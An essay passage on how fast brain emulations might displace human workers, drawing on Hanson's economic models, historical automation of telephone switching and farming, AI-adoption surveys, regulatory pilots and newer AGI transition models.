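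Early emulations without robot bodies could still help human builders work faster. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that physical production will first grow through people working under AI direction, before robots take over more of the labor. Emulated engineers could similarly plan a construction site around the clock and answer every electrician's question at once. They could not make concrete set faster or relieve the shortage of electricians.

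But the changeover would require only the stock of machines that run emulations to grow 70-fold, not the whole economy. One industry can grow much faster than the rest by taking workers, materials and power from them. AI computing already doubles about every seven months, while the world economy takes around two decades to double. At AI computing's pace, 10 million machines would become 700 million in about three and a half years. The machines would also need enough electricity. If generation quadrupled in six years, as in Binder's forecast, and all of the increase went to emulations, each of the 700 million machines could draw 15 kilowatts, 750 times the 20 watts a human brain uses.

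## How quickly would employers and governments let emulations take over jobs?

The calculations so far have assumed that emulations could take a job once they cost less than the person doing it and somebody had built the machines. In practice, an employer would also have to trust the emulations, get permission to use them and hand over the work.

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, Hanson wrote that it might take "months or years" for regulators to approve emulations, for developers to learn how to sell them, and for customers to get used to them and reorganize their workplaces. He didn't say how long each step would take. He also assumed that sales would begin only when an emulation cost substantially less than a human worker. If employers waited until emulations cost half as much as human workers, each profession would switch one cost halving later than if employers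 switched when the costs were equal. That would be a two-year delay if costs halve every two years.

In 1994, Hanson gave another reason for delay. People learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, and no two jobs are quite alike. A fast emulation could read the manuals in an afternoon, but its human colleagues would teach it the rest at human speed. Copying makes this less of a problem. If one emulation took six months to learn the work of a hospital's billing office, the hospital could then copy it to fill all 40 jobs there. Forty small firms with different billing systems would each need their own trainee, but all 40 trainees could start on the same day. Learning on the job would therefore add months to the changeover, or years if most employers waited to see other employers' results.

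### Why Hanson still expects a quick takeover

Some new technologies almost eliminate the old ones. Asphalt roads carry far more traffic than gravel roads, and most buildings in hot, rich places have air conditioning. Other new technologies share the work with older ones for centuries. Builders who have steel still use wood, and people who own cars still walk. Hanson has argued that the outcome depends on how large the new technology's average advantage is compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. A car is much better than walking for a trip across the county but useless for crossing a room. Technologies that take over almost completely tend to come from one or a few key inventions and to arrive all at once.

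Hanson expects emulations to displace almost all human workers over a short period. He reasons that a model of a brain either works as a person or doesn't, and that once it works, it can do nearly everything that person could. It also runs on hardware that keeps improving, while human brains stay the same. He expects a slower contest between emulations and AI software.

Employers would have to change little to use emulations, because an emulation could fill an existing job, whereas a new machine often requires a company to redesign jobs around it. A company could give an emulated payroll clerk the previous clerk's login, phone number and manager. It could even hire the emulation through its normal procedure, with an interview and a trial period.

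Differences in pay weaken the argument, though. An emulation costs about the same to run in any desk job, but some people earn 20 times as much as others. While emulations are expensive, their advantage over human workers would therefore vary greatly between jobs. Once they cost less than almost anyone earns, they would have an advantage in nearly all of these jobs. By Hanson's own rule, emulations would take over quickly if they were cheap from the start. If they started out expensive, they would share the work with people until their costs fell.

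### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones in November 1919. Dial service covered 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Around that time, Congress heard warnings that machines would take over completely within a few years. AT&T converted its last manual exchange in June 1978.

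*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took so long to automate. The company had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew the technology well, so a lack of money or information cannot explain the delay.

AT&T didn't automate its telephone switching sooner partly because the early automatic switches weren't good enough. The company tried them in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved much money nor improved the service. By 1917, its engineers expected automatic switching to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80%, and the company recommended it for large cities.

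The other early obstacle was that operators did much more than connect calls. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. To replace them, AT&T needed new telephones, new directories and sometimes new buildings. In large cities, a telephone number began with the name of an exchange, which nobody could dial until AT&T matched letters to the numbers on the dial. Customers also had to learn to dial, and some resented doing it themselves.

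Feigenbaum and Gross describe this problem with a simple model. Each of a company's activities combines a task of its own with one central task that they all share, such as connecting calls. Automating the central task saves an amount α/2 in each activity, but costs an amount β because the machine fits badly with the tasks that people still do by hand. Automating the central task alone can pay only if

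α/2 > β

If a switch saves 20 cents per call but the poor fit costs 25 cents, the company loses five cents on every call, even if the switch is free. An emulation working at human speed would do the job much as a person does, so β would be close to zero, and most of the reorganization AT&T had to do would be unnecessary.

After 1919, the main obstacle was the cost of converting small exchanges. The number of possible connections grows with roughly the square of the number of subscribers, so operators became much more expensive as a network grew, and replacing them saved the most in big cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly converted to dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 people when it converted. The economist Michael Webb explains in 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb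 on whether AI will soon cause job loss* that a rural exchange might have only one operator, so AT&T would pay for a complete set of new equipment to save one wage.

The 30 years before the Norfolk exchange make up about a third of the total delay. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute those years to immature equipment and the need to reorganize, without saying how much each contributed. They attribute most of the other 59 years to cost, so reorganization probably accounts for less than a third of the delay. State-owned telephone services were just as slow, so AT&T's monopoly is not an obvious explanation. Britain and Australia both began replacing their manual exchanges in 1912, and finished in 1976 and 1991 respectively.

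Small employers would find it easier to adopt emulations than AT&T found it to automate small telephone exchanges. A village shop could rent an emulated accountant from a distant data center for two hours a week, with no new equipment. But if a village school replaced its only caretaker with an emulation in a robot body, the savings from one wage would have to cover the cost of the body, so physical jobs like that might remain human for a long time.

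The operators' later history also suggests that emulations would face more resistance. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that the loss of operator jobs did not reduce employment among later generations of young women, who found clerical and service jobs instead. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later. The switches that replaced operators could not do clerical or service work, but emulations could compete for office jobs too. Displaced workers would then have fewer jobs to move into, so many more people would have a reason to ask politicians for protection.

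### Why farmers kept their horses

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960. Tractors replaced most of them, and cars and trucks replaced some. Many economists thought farmers had been irrationally slow to switch. One study of the corn belt concluded that in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, there was another who should have bought one.

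Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, tested whether costs alone could explain why farmers took so long to adopt tractors. Farmers in their model rent whichever mix of tractors, horses and labor is most profitable each year. They have no old habits, no trouble borrowing and nothing to learn. With actual prices and wages from 1910 to 1960, the number of tractors in the model closely followed the real number.

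Two changes account for most of this result. The average quality of tractors more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while their price changed little. Farm wages fell by half between 1930 and 1934, then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Farming with horses takes more labor than farming with tractors, so low wages made it cheaper to keep horses. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s.

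By this account, nearly all of the delay came from cost and quality. But the test is less strict than it sounds, because the economists chose some of the model's settings to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted farm productivity so that total output matched the actual figure every year. They showed that the delay can be explained without assuming farmers were reluctant, though some may have been.

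Early tractors also couldn't do every job. Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* found that tractors spread rapidly in the narrow uses that suited them, but spread further only after more versatile designs appeared. A farmer whose tractor could plow a field but not weed between the rows still had to keep horses for weeding. Similarly, an emulated nurse without a robot body could keep records and advise patients, but the hospital would still need somebody to lift patients.

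Rising wages pushed farmers toward tractors after 1940, but emulations would probably push human wages down. A worker who accepted half pay would stay competitive until the cost of running an emulation halved again, which might take two more years. A minimum wage could prevent the lowest-paid workers from accepting less, so it might speed up their replacement.

The table compares the causes of these delays. It also includes hybrid corn, a more productive kind of seed that American farmers adopted quickly.

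| Change | Time taken | Role of cost and quality | Role of reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first automatic switch to AT&T's first dial exchange | 30 years | Large, because early switches saved little | Large, because operators' work affected most of the business |
| From AT&T's first dial exchange to its last | 59 years | Most of the delay, because small exchanges saved too little | Smaller, because AT&T had developed a standard procedure |
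| From horses to tractors | About 50 years | Nearly all of the delay in Manuelli and Seshadri's model | None in the model, though some is possible |
| Hybrid corn, from 10% to 90% of its final use | 4–12 years | Depended on how well the seed suited local conditions | Very small |

Hybrid corn is the closest precedent for a worker who can take over a job without changes to it. Farmers could plant it in the same fields in much the same way as before, and they could try a few rows first. An employer could test an emulation just as easily by renting it for a week. Corn spread unusually fast. Most innovations take 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their final use, according to research that Manuelli and Seshadri cite. If employers adopted emulations at corn's pace, and that pace was symmetrical around the halfway point, going from 10% to 50% would still take two to six years.

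### What companies do with AI today

AI is now spreading faster than electricity or computers did. The Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they used AI for any purpose in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among companies with at least 250 employees, the share rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

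If the overall share kept rising at the same pace, half of American businesses would use AI by about the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT came out. According to 80,000 Hours' account of Webb's research, electricity and computers each took about 30 years to reach 50% adoption. The comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it is, because a business counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot one question.

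Companies that use AI often use it lightly. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of companies used AI. That is much higher than the figure in the Census survey, which uses a different question and covers different companies. But the executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their companies in the past three years. The executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

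The Census Bureau also asked businesses how AI had affected their number of employees. In the survey that ended in February 2026, 2.3% of the answers reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Among businesses that used AI, 44% said it helped employees with work they already did, while only 10% said it had taken over a task from an employee.

These employment figures are a poor guide to emulations. AI that helps an accountant write emails leaves most of the job to the accountant, but an emulated accountant could do the whole job. The figures are also changing quickly. Among businesses where AI had taken over some tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over a large number of them rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

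Tabarrok reports that 64% of businesses using AI had changed nothing else in order to use it, so a product that fits into existing work can spread without much reorganization. But almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, three-quarters of American businesses had not used AI in the previous two weeks, even though AI chatbots are cheap, easy to try and widely advertised. Some had no use for it, and others may not have known that an employee was using it, but many employers are evidently slow to try something that costs very little.

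### Replacing people without firing them

An employer that wanted to avoid layoffs could stop replacing people who left. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Webb gives the example of McDonald's, where he says half of new workers might leave within six months. If the company automated everything and stopped hiring, it would have few employees left after a year or so.

Professional jobs would take much longer to turn over. If a tenth of a law firm's staff left each year, half would be gone after 6.6 years. Emulations could undercut professionals before other workers, but replacing people only as they leave would be slowest in professional jobs.

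New companies would not have this problem. A law firm that started with emulated lawyers would have nobody to replace, and if it charged half as much as its rivals, they might not be able to wait 6.6 years. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger companies were more likely to use AI, which is some evidence that new companies would move first.

### Permission in steps

Many of the best-paid professions have legal protection. Webb found that exposure to AI was highest in jobs at about the 88th percentile of pay, such as lawyer and accountant. Professional bodies in law and medicine help decide who may practice, and Webb expects them to lobby hard against machines that could lower their members' pay. Emulations would first compete with many of these professionals, so regulation could delay emulations longest in the professions where they would be most profitable.

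As an example, Webb asked whether an AI would be legally allowed to prescribe medicine in ten years' time. Utah already let an AI system renew existing prescriptions, and in October 2026 it approved a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne, in a service that starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterward. After that, doctors check a sample each week.

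In a one-year trial in Utah, an AI system can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor, but only ones that patients put on their skin (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026). It is one of three new AI trials in the state, and the others cover prescription refills and treatment plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

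Emulations could pass some stages of a scheme like this quickly. A skin doctor who saw 25 patients a day would take 20 working days to see 500. Twenty emulated copies of that doctor could do it in one day, if enough patients came. But a one-year trial takes a year however many copies are working. A regulator who wanted to slow emulations down, or watch for problems that appear gradually, would therefore have to require a minimum length of time rather than a minimum number of cases.

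Utah has also approved only a tiny part of what a doctor does. A state that approved emulations one treatment at a time could take decades to work through a family doctor's job. Licensing the whole person would be much faster. An emulated doctor would have the training and memories of someone who had already passed the exams, so a regulator might let every copy use the original's license. One decision could then admit thousands of doctors. If each copy needed its own license, the number of examiners could limit how fast emulations entered the profession.

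### Could governments ban emulations?

Voters might demand a ban. In 1994, Hanson expected strong opposition to workers who were both machines and competitors, and he thought governments might prohibit emulation altogether or restrict copying. But he thought that without a world government or a strong international agreement, some country would go ahead, and a ban would only delay the changeover. Even a world government might fail to catch people who ran emulations in secret.

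By 2008, Hanson was arguing that a ban would need "global and draconian enforcement", because cheap emulations would create so much wealth that a black market would grow quickly wherever enforcement was weaker. He thought large numbers of emulations would exist regardless, and that laws would mostly determine whether they were illegal workers, somebody's property, or free people who had to pay rent for their hardware.

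His argument is convincing for cheap emulations but much less so for expensive ones. On today's chips, one emulation would use as much power as roughly 10,000 American homes, which would be hard to hide. Advanced chips also come from so few suppliers that governments could enforce an early ban by monitoring those suppliers. If an emulation eventually needed only 15 kilowatts, it could run in an ordinary building, and inspectors would have far more places to search.

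A ban on emulated workers would probably last longer for services that people receive in person than for work that can be sent across a border as a file. A hospital could not easily hide an illegal emulated surgeon, but a software company could buy a program from a foreign supplier without knowing whether a person or an emulation had written it. To protect its programmers, a country would have to restrict software imports as well as ban emulations.

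Hanson also warned in 1994 that a political delay, like a scientific one, could make the change more sudden. Suppose a country banned emulations just as their running cost reached $1 million a year. If costs halved every two years, an emulation would cost about $31,000 a year when the ban ended ten years later, less than the median worker's $50,000. The ban would have given everyone ten more years to prepare, but emulations could then enter most professions at once instead of gradually over 8.6 years.

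Hanson recommended taxing emulations and giving the money to people who lost out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than under a ban. If the tax took half of what an emulation earned, running costs would have to fall by another half before the emulation could compete. With costs halving every two years, that would delay the takeover of each profession by only two years. Hanson warned that governments might not be able to identify the losers, and that the tax could take money from emulations who were each poor and give it to richer humans. He also thought especially heavy taxes could provoke emulations to revolt.

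### Seizure and rivalry between countries

Shulman thought governments would want to control emulations themselves. In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky published, he argued that selling emulations freely would drive wages below what humans need to live on, upset the military balance, and force democracies either to deny emulations the vote or to let them take over politically. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology in the hands of a private company. He also thought a company's chief executive might hesitate to release emulations if doing so could destroy the economy that gave its profits value.

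In Shulman's scenario, a government runs a secret project like the one that built the first atomic bomb. It scans only skilled people it trusts to be loyal, then tests their copies thoroughly and regularly restores them from earlier versions so that their values don't drift. The emulations could work on weapons, surveillance and better emulation technology for years without taking any civilian jobs. The changeover might therefore start later than under private ownership, but it could also be shorter if the government eventually released a much cheaper version.

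Hanson replied that copies of the same person might not stay loyal to one another or to the state, since even twins fight and political movements split. He also expected information to leak. Shulman agreed that leaks were possible, and noted that the American bomb project lost secrets to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathized with communism. But he thought a project whose staff shared its aims could keep its secrets better.

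Shulman's case for seizure is stronger if emulations need a lot of hardware, because companies would then have to run them in large data centers, which a government could take over. Because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, very few governments could run many emulations soon after the first one worked. If emulations ran on cheap, widely available machines, seizing one company would do little once its methods had leaked.

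Rivalry between countries would pressure governments to allow emulations sooner. Suppose two countries had economies of equal size, and only one let emulations build and run its factories. If that country's economy then doubled every two years while the other's did not grow, it would be eight times as large after six years. Few governments would risk falling that far behind to protect jobs. Even a government that preferred to wait might approve emulations because it expected others to do so. The same pressure could make an agreement to wait attractive to both sides, and the agreement would be easier to verify if there were only a few chip suppliers.

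Such pressure would affect some professions more than others. A government worried about a rival's army or industry would have strong reasons to approve emulated engineers, programmers and scientists quickly. It would gain much less from approving emulated dentists or divorce lawyers, and professional bodies could keep delaying their approval for years.

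## How long do the published estimates say it would take, and how were they reached?

Nearly every published estimate of how long the changeover would take comes from Hanson. He used two methods: a mathematical model of how work passes from people to machines, and an extrapolation from the spread of farming and industry. Newer models by other economists deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task a person can, but much of their mathematics would also apply to emulations.

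### Four years from a quarter of jobs to three-quarters

In the 2001 paper that contains the rental formula, Hanson calculated that machines, including both ordinary computers and emulations, could go from doing 25% of all types of job to 75% in four years. He imagined the job types in a line, ordered from the smallest human advantage over machines to the largest. Machines do the jobs at the start of the line and take over jobs further along as computers get cheaper.

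Four quantities determine where the border is:

- **b** is the share of job types that machines do.
- **a** is the human advantage in the border job, meaning the number of machines it takes to replace one person there.
- **r** is the yearly rental of one machine.
- **y** is output per person.

At the border, a person costs the same as the machines that could replace them, so the wage equals a × r, where a is the number of machines needed to replace one person and r is the yearly rent for each machine. If a machine rents for $20,000 a year and three are needed to replace a person, the wage is $60,000 a year.

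The wage also depends on how much work people still have. In the model, every type of job receives the same share of all pay for work, so people who do a quarter of the job types share a quarter of the pay. If s is the share of output that pays for work, the wage is s × (1 − b) × y. Both expressions describe the same wage, so

a / (1 − b) = s × y / r

When output grows or machines get cheaper, the right side rises, and the border has to move until the left side catches up. Hanson supposes that the human advantage is three times as large in the job 75% of the way along the line as in the job 25% of the way along. Meanwhile, the share of job types left to people falls from 75% to 25%, which is another factor of three. On the right side, he assumes that output per person grows by 22% a year and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 35% a year. Rentals fall as fast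 as prices if the interest rate stays the same. In natural logarithms, the time needed is

(ln 3 + ln 3) / (0.22 + 0.35) = 2.20 / 0.57 = 3.9 years

The table shows the same calculation with other assumptions. Its last column gives the human wage when machines do 75% of job types, as a percentage of the wage when they did 25%.

| Change to Hanson's assumptions | Years from 25% to 75% | Human wage at the end |
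|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 78% |
| Human advantage varies tenfold | 6.0 | 125% |
| Human advantage is the same in every job | 1.9 | 51% |
| Output per person grows 5% a year | 5.5 | 44% |
| Computer prices halve every year | 2.4 | 57% |
| Computer prices halve every four years | 5.6 | 114% |
| Tenfold advantage and 5% growth | 8.6 | 51% |

With Hanson's numbers, output per person more than doubles over the four years, but wages fall by about a fifth because the same number of people compete for a third as many types of job. If the economy grows more slowly, workers have more time but end up worse off.

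Since every type of job gets the same share of pay, machines earn half of all pay for work when they do half of the job types. If the human advantage rises by the same percentage at every step along the line, machines go from doing none of the job types to doing half of them in three to four years. This is the closest the model comes to the changeover, although the machines' half of pay includes the earnings of ordinary computers.

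The 22% growth rate fits the rest of Hanson's model, though he did not derive it. In a simpler version of the model, with the population growing 1.5% a year and general technology improving 1% a year, the economy grows 4.3% a year before machines can replace workers and 45% a year afterward. With the same settings, the line-of-jobs model gives growth of about 26% a year per person while the border moves from 25% to 75%, which takes 3.6 years. The 45% rate, which doubles the economy every 18 months, is sensitive to the settings. Raising the assumed contributions of labor and capital by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months, while reserving a fifth of human work for people lengthens it to 27 months.

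The simpler version describes emulations better because it assumes that a machine intelligence is equally good at every job. Hanson gave no duration for this case, but his equations imply that machines would earn half of all pay for work about 11 months after they first became worth buying. Real emulations would probably fall between the two versions. They could do most desk jobs about equally well, but they would still enter professions at different times because pay differs and some jobs need robot bodies.

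### What the four-year result assumes

Hanson calls his estimates conservative. They are conservative about how fast technology improves, but not about how fast machines can be deployed, because he assumes that owners can build any number of them instantly. To move the border from 25% to 75% in four years, the amount of computing at work has to grow 27-fold relative to the number of people, doubling about every ten months. AI computing has recently grown faster than that, but from a base much too small to do a quarter of the world's work. The time needed to build factories and power stations would therefore lengthen the four years, probably by more than anything else he left out.

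His machines also never wear out, but this assumption matters much less. If a tenth of them failed each year, their rental price would be higher but would still fall at the same rate, so the border would reach each job about four months later and move at nearly the same speed.

Interest rates could have a larger effect. Hanson holds them constant even though economic growth increases tenfold. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save, so borrowers would probably have to offer higher rates. If the interest rate rose from 10% to 50% while the border moved from 25% to 75%, the move would take five years instead of four. The model also leaves out the time employers need to adopt machines and governments need to approve them. It also omits new kinds of jobs, some of which might suit people better than machines.

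Other omissions make the four-year estimate too long. The model assumes that the human advantage in each job never changes, so machines take over more jobs only as hardware gets cheaper and the economy grows. If better software also halved the number of machines needed for each job every year, the border would move from 25% to 75% in 1.7 years. Hanson also assumes that doubling every input to the economy less than doubles output, and that faster economic growth does not speed up technological progress.

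In one variation, he replaced the fixed rate of technological progress with one that depends on experience, as in the learning curves for aircraft and chips. Each doubling of the number of computers ever made cuts their cost by 46%, and general technology improves with the total amount of goods ever produced. The economy then doubles every 16 years, about as fast as it did when he wrote. If machines take over just under 4% of human work, the doubling time falls to 13 months. With fixed rates of progress, the same change would have cut it only to 14 years.

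Once machines do 4% of human work, the equations no longer have a steady growth rate. Growth makes computers cheaper, cheaper computers add to growth, and each round of gains is larger than the last. In reality, a shortage of energy, materials or factories would eventually stop this, but the model has no such limits, so this variation doesn't estimate how long the changeover would take. The 4% also depends on how fast computers improve with experience. Recent AI chip prices have fallen 26% with each doubling of experience. At that pace, steady growth would break down when machines did about a fifth of human work, provided general technology also improved faster, by enough to keep the original 16-year doubling time. Hanson kept progress at a fixed rate in his main results so that nobody could attribute such dramatic results to an unusual feature of the model.

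### Extrapolating from farming and industry

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took a very different approach, which needs no figures for brains or wages. He treated human history as a series of eras in which the world economy doubled at regular intervals, and fitted two formulas to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. One formula simply adds up several economies that grow side by side. The other lets a new economy either displace the old one or build on it, so the shift between eras can be sudden or gradual. These are the results from his revision of May 2000:

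| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, flexible formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | No separate era |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next era, if the pattern continues | 18 days to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson pointed out that each past shift to a new economic era took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. The shift to farming took a few thousand years, when the economy had been taking almost a quarter of a million years to double. The shift to industry took a few centuries, compared with a previous doubling time of about 900 years. By his figures, the economy now doubles about every 15 years, so the changeover to emulated workers should take less than 15 years.

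In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson said the transition would take "ten years or less". A summary of his 2023 workshop talk, *What if Cheap Emulations?*, gives less than a decade. In 2016, Fox Business' *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next* quoted only his general rule that growth speeds up "within a previous doubling time".

The rule sets an upper limit but gives little indication of how far below it the transition might fall. If "a few" means three, the shift to farming took about 1.3% of the earlier doubling time and the shift to industry took about 33%. Applied to 15 years, those percentages give about ten weeks and five years. The "just five years" that Hanson mentioned to MIT in 2016 matches the industrial figure.

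Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, described such a shift year by year. World growth is 6% in 2040 and rises in 2041 by no more than an ordinary fluctuation. It then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046, raising output about 28-fold over those five years. The IEEE Spectrum article also assumes a shift as gradual as the industrial one, but in its scenario the economy is doubling every year three years after the first noticeable change, and might grow a million-fold in the next two. In the growth-eras paper, the economy grows by a larger factor within six years than in the previous two million. In all three versions, upheaval comes five or six years after the first signs, though the amount of growth differs enormously.

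All of the published estimates start from the point when world growth visibly speeds up, which could be well after the first profitable emulation. Hanson suggests that a new kind of economy grows at its own fast pace even while it is too small to notice. If the number of emulated workers doubled every month, it would grow from 1,000 to 3.5 billion, the size of today's human workforce, in less than two years. If it doubled every year, that would take 22 years. The length of the changeover therefore depends heavily on the projected doubling time, which is one of the least reliable numbers in these estimates.

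### How much can two earlier shifts show?

Hanson is extrapolating from two shifts, or three if the spread of early humans counts as a shift from the growth of animal brains, and the evidence for them is poor. Nobody measured world output before the last few centuries. Hanson's main source was a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who combined population estimates with figures for income per person. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the main alternative, by Angus Maddison, to a 1978 population atlas for the years before 1500. De Long's population figures after 10,000 BC come from the same atlas, so the two series can't confirm each other. For earlier dates, Hanson substituted just two population estimates, and his growth rate for the hunting era depends heavily on them. AI Impacts' *Historical economic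 growth trends* considers De Long's series plausible and finds that its own conclusions about long-run growth do not depend on the figures from before 10,000 BC.

Hanson's forecast also changed a great deal, though no new historical data explained the change. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to a mailing list, Hanson put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In his model of machine intelligence, he cited an early version of the growth-eras paper for a median of one to two years, with the shift coming around 2025. By May 2000, his preferred formula gave about two weeks. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

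Hanson tested the formulas by using only data up to 1900 to predict how much output would grow by 2000. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The flexible formula predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of the industrial era in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson still preferred the flexible formula because it fitted the complete data slightly better and described three familiar eras. With his fitted numbers, the flexible formula predicts that world output would almost triple between 2000 and 2020, but it only about doubled.

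Hanson himself had doubts about sudden change. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he expected explosive growth in roughly a century and a half if historical trends continued. When the 2004 essay came out, the programmer Hal Finney quoted the earlier essay, which said "it just takes a lot of time for the world economy to absorb" even a technology as broad as the computer, and asked how both could be right. The 2004 essay contains a partial answer. Computers have mostly made workers more productive, so slow population growth still limited the economy. Emulations would remove that limit. But employers would still need time to absorb them, and the extrapolation doesn't explain why they would do so faster than they absorbed computers.

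### A smooth curve instead of eras

The economist David Roodman doubts that the eras are needed at all. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets bigger. Leaving out random shocks and other adjustments, it is

growth rate = s × (world output)^B

where s is a constant. If B were zero, growth would be steady. Roodman's estimate, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, and each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. On his graph, the arrival of farming and industry are gentle waves around a straight line. If the trend continued, output would become infinite, in a median year of 2047. Roodman knows that this is impossible, and takes it as a sign that growth is less stable than the last two centuries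 suggest.

The important difference for the changeover is how fast growth accelerates. In Hanson's 2004 example, growth rises from 6% to 50% a year in four years. On Roodman's curve, without the random shocks, the same rise takes about 27 years. A smooth curve also has no shifts between eras, so it can't be used to estimate how long the next shift would last.

The data do not settle which reading is right. Roodman conceded, in a reply to Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". When fitted to data up to 1700, his model gave only about a 10% chance that output would be as high as it actually was in 1820. Another commenter objected that a model with three separate eras has more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel thought that growth in earlier periods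 might have been too messy for either description. In the LessWrong discussion *phase transitions and agi*, one participant accepted farming as a clear break but not industry, because incomes in Europe had already been rising for centuries. That would leave Hanson with only one good example, the one that implies ten weeks instead of five years.

Recent work on productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, raises a different problem. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Philippon's earlier *Additive Growth* (2023) found that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These results don't directly contradict Hanson's eras, because total output also depends on population and capital. But they suggest that the rise of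 industry was several smaller shifts over almost three centuries, so an estimate based on the length of a single industrial shift depends on the dates chosen for its start and end.

The comments on Garfinkel's essay include another way to estimate the changeover. One participant imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years and adds about five percentage points to world growth by the time it is a tenth of the total. If the rest of the economy stood still, the automated part would grow from a tenth to half of the total in roughly three to six years. That is close to Hanson's figures, but it comes from an assumed growth rate for one sector rather than from the history of farming.

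### What newer models add

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulated the path to full automation. They break work into very small tasks and assume that a task can be automated once computers can handle its complexity. In one scenario, machines can do every task within five years, and in another within 20. Korinek and Suh chose these time spans as inputs rather than deriving them from the model. They based them on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 statement that AGI might be five to 20 years away.

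In the simulation's five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, well before machines can do everything. This is because machines need capital to run on. While many tasks still need people and there is enough capital for the automated ones, workers are scarce and wages stay high. Once the share of automated tasks passes a threshold, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need, and people have to compete directly with machines.

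That threshold depends on the amount of capital. The simulated economy starts with machines doing 61% of tasks, but workers still receive 66% of income because their tasks are essential. If capital stayed at its starting level, the threshold would come at 82% of tasks, and workers' share of income would have fallen to 18% by then. Workers would therefore lose most of their share of income while about a fifth of all tasks were automated. Hanson's model has no such sudden drop, because each job type always gets the same share of pay. If the newer model is more accurate, machines could do more than half of the tasks for a long time without earning most of the pay, and then start earning most of it very quickly.

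Saving and investment can delay the collapse in wages or even reverse it. In another scenario, a burst of automation pushes wages down, but machines still can't do some tasks. After about nine years, the economy has built enough capital to make workers scarce again, and wages recover. Such a recovery would be less likely with emulations, because there would be few tasks that none of them could do. It could still happen if laws or customers reserved enough work for humans. In the five- and 20-year scenarios, where no work is reserved for humans, the economy eventually grows 18% a year, much slower than under either of Hanson's methods.

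*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) gives no durations but describes two paths. If computing power is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least computing, and wages change without sudden jumps. If computing power is plentiful, employers automate each task as soon as somebody finds out how, and workers in that task can suddenly lose their jobs and much of their pay.

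Restrepo expects sudden losses for one task at a time, but a working method of brain emulation would make it possible to automate all desk jobs together. If hardware were scarce, the order in which emulations took over jobs would depend on what each job pays, not on how much computing each task needs. Most professions could suffer sudden losses in the same year if there were a large hardware overhang.

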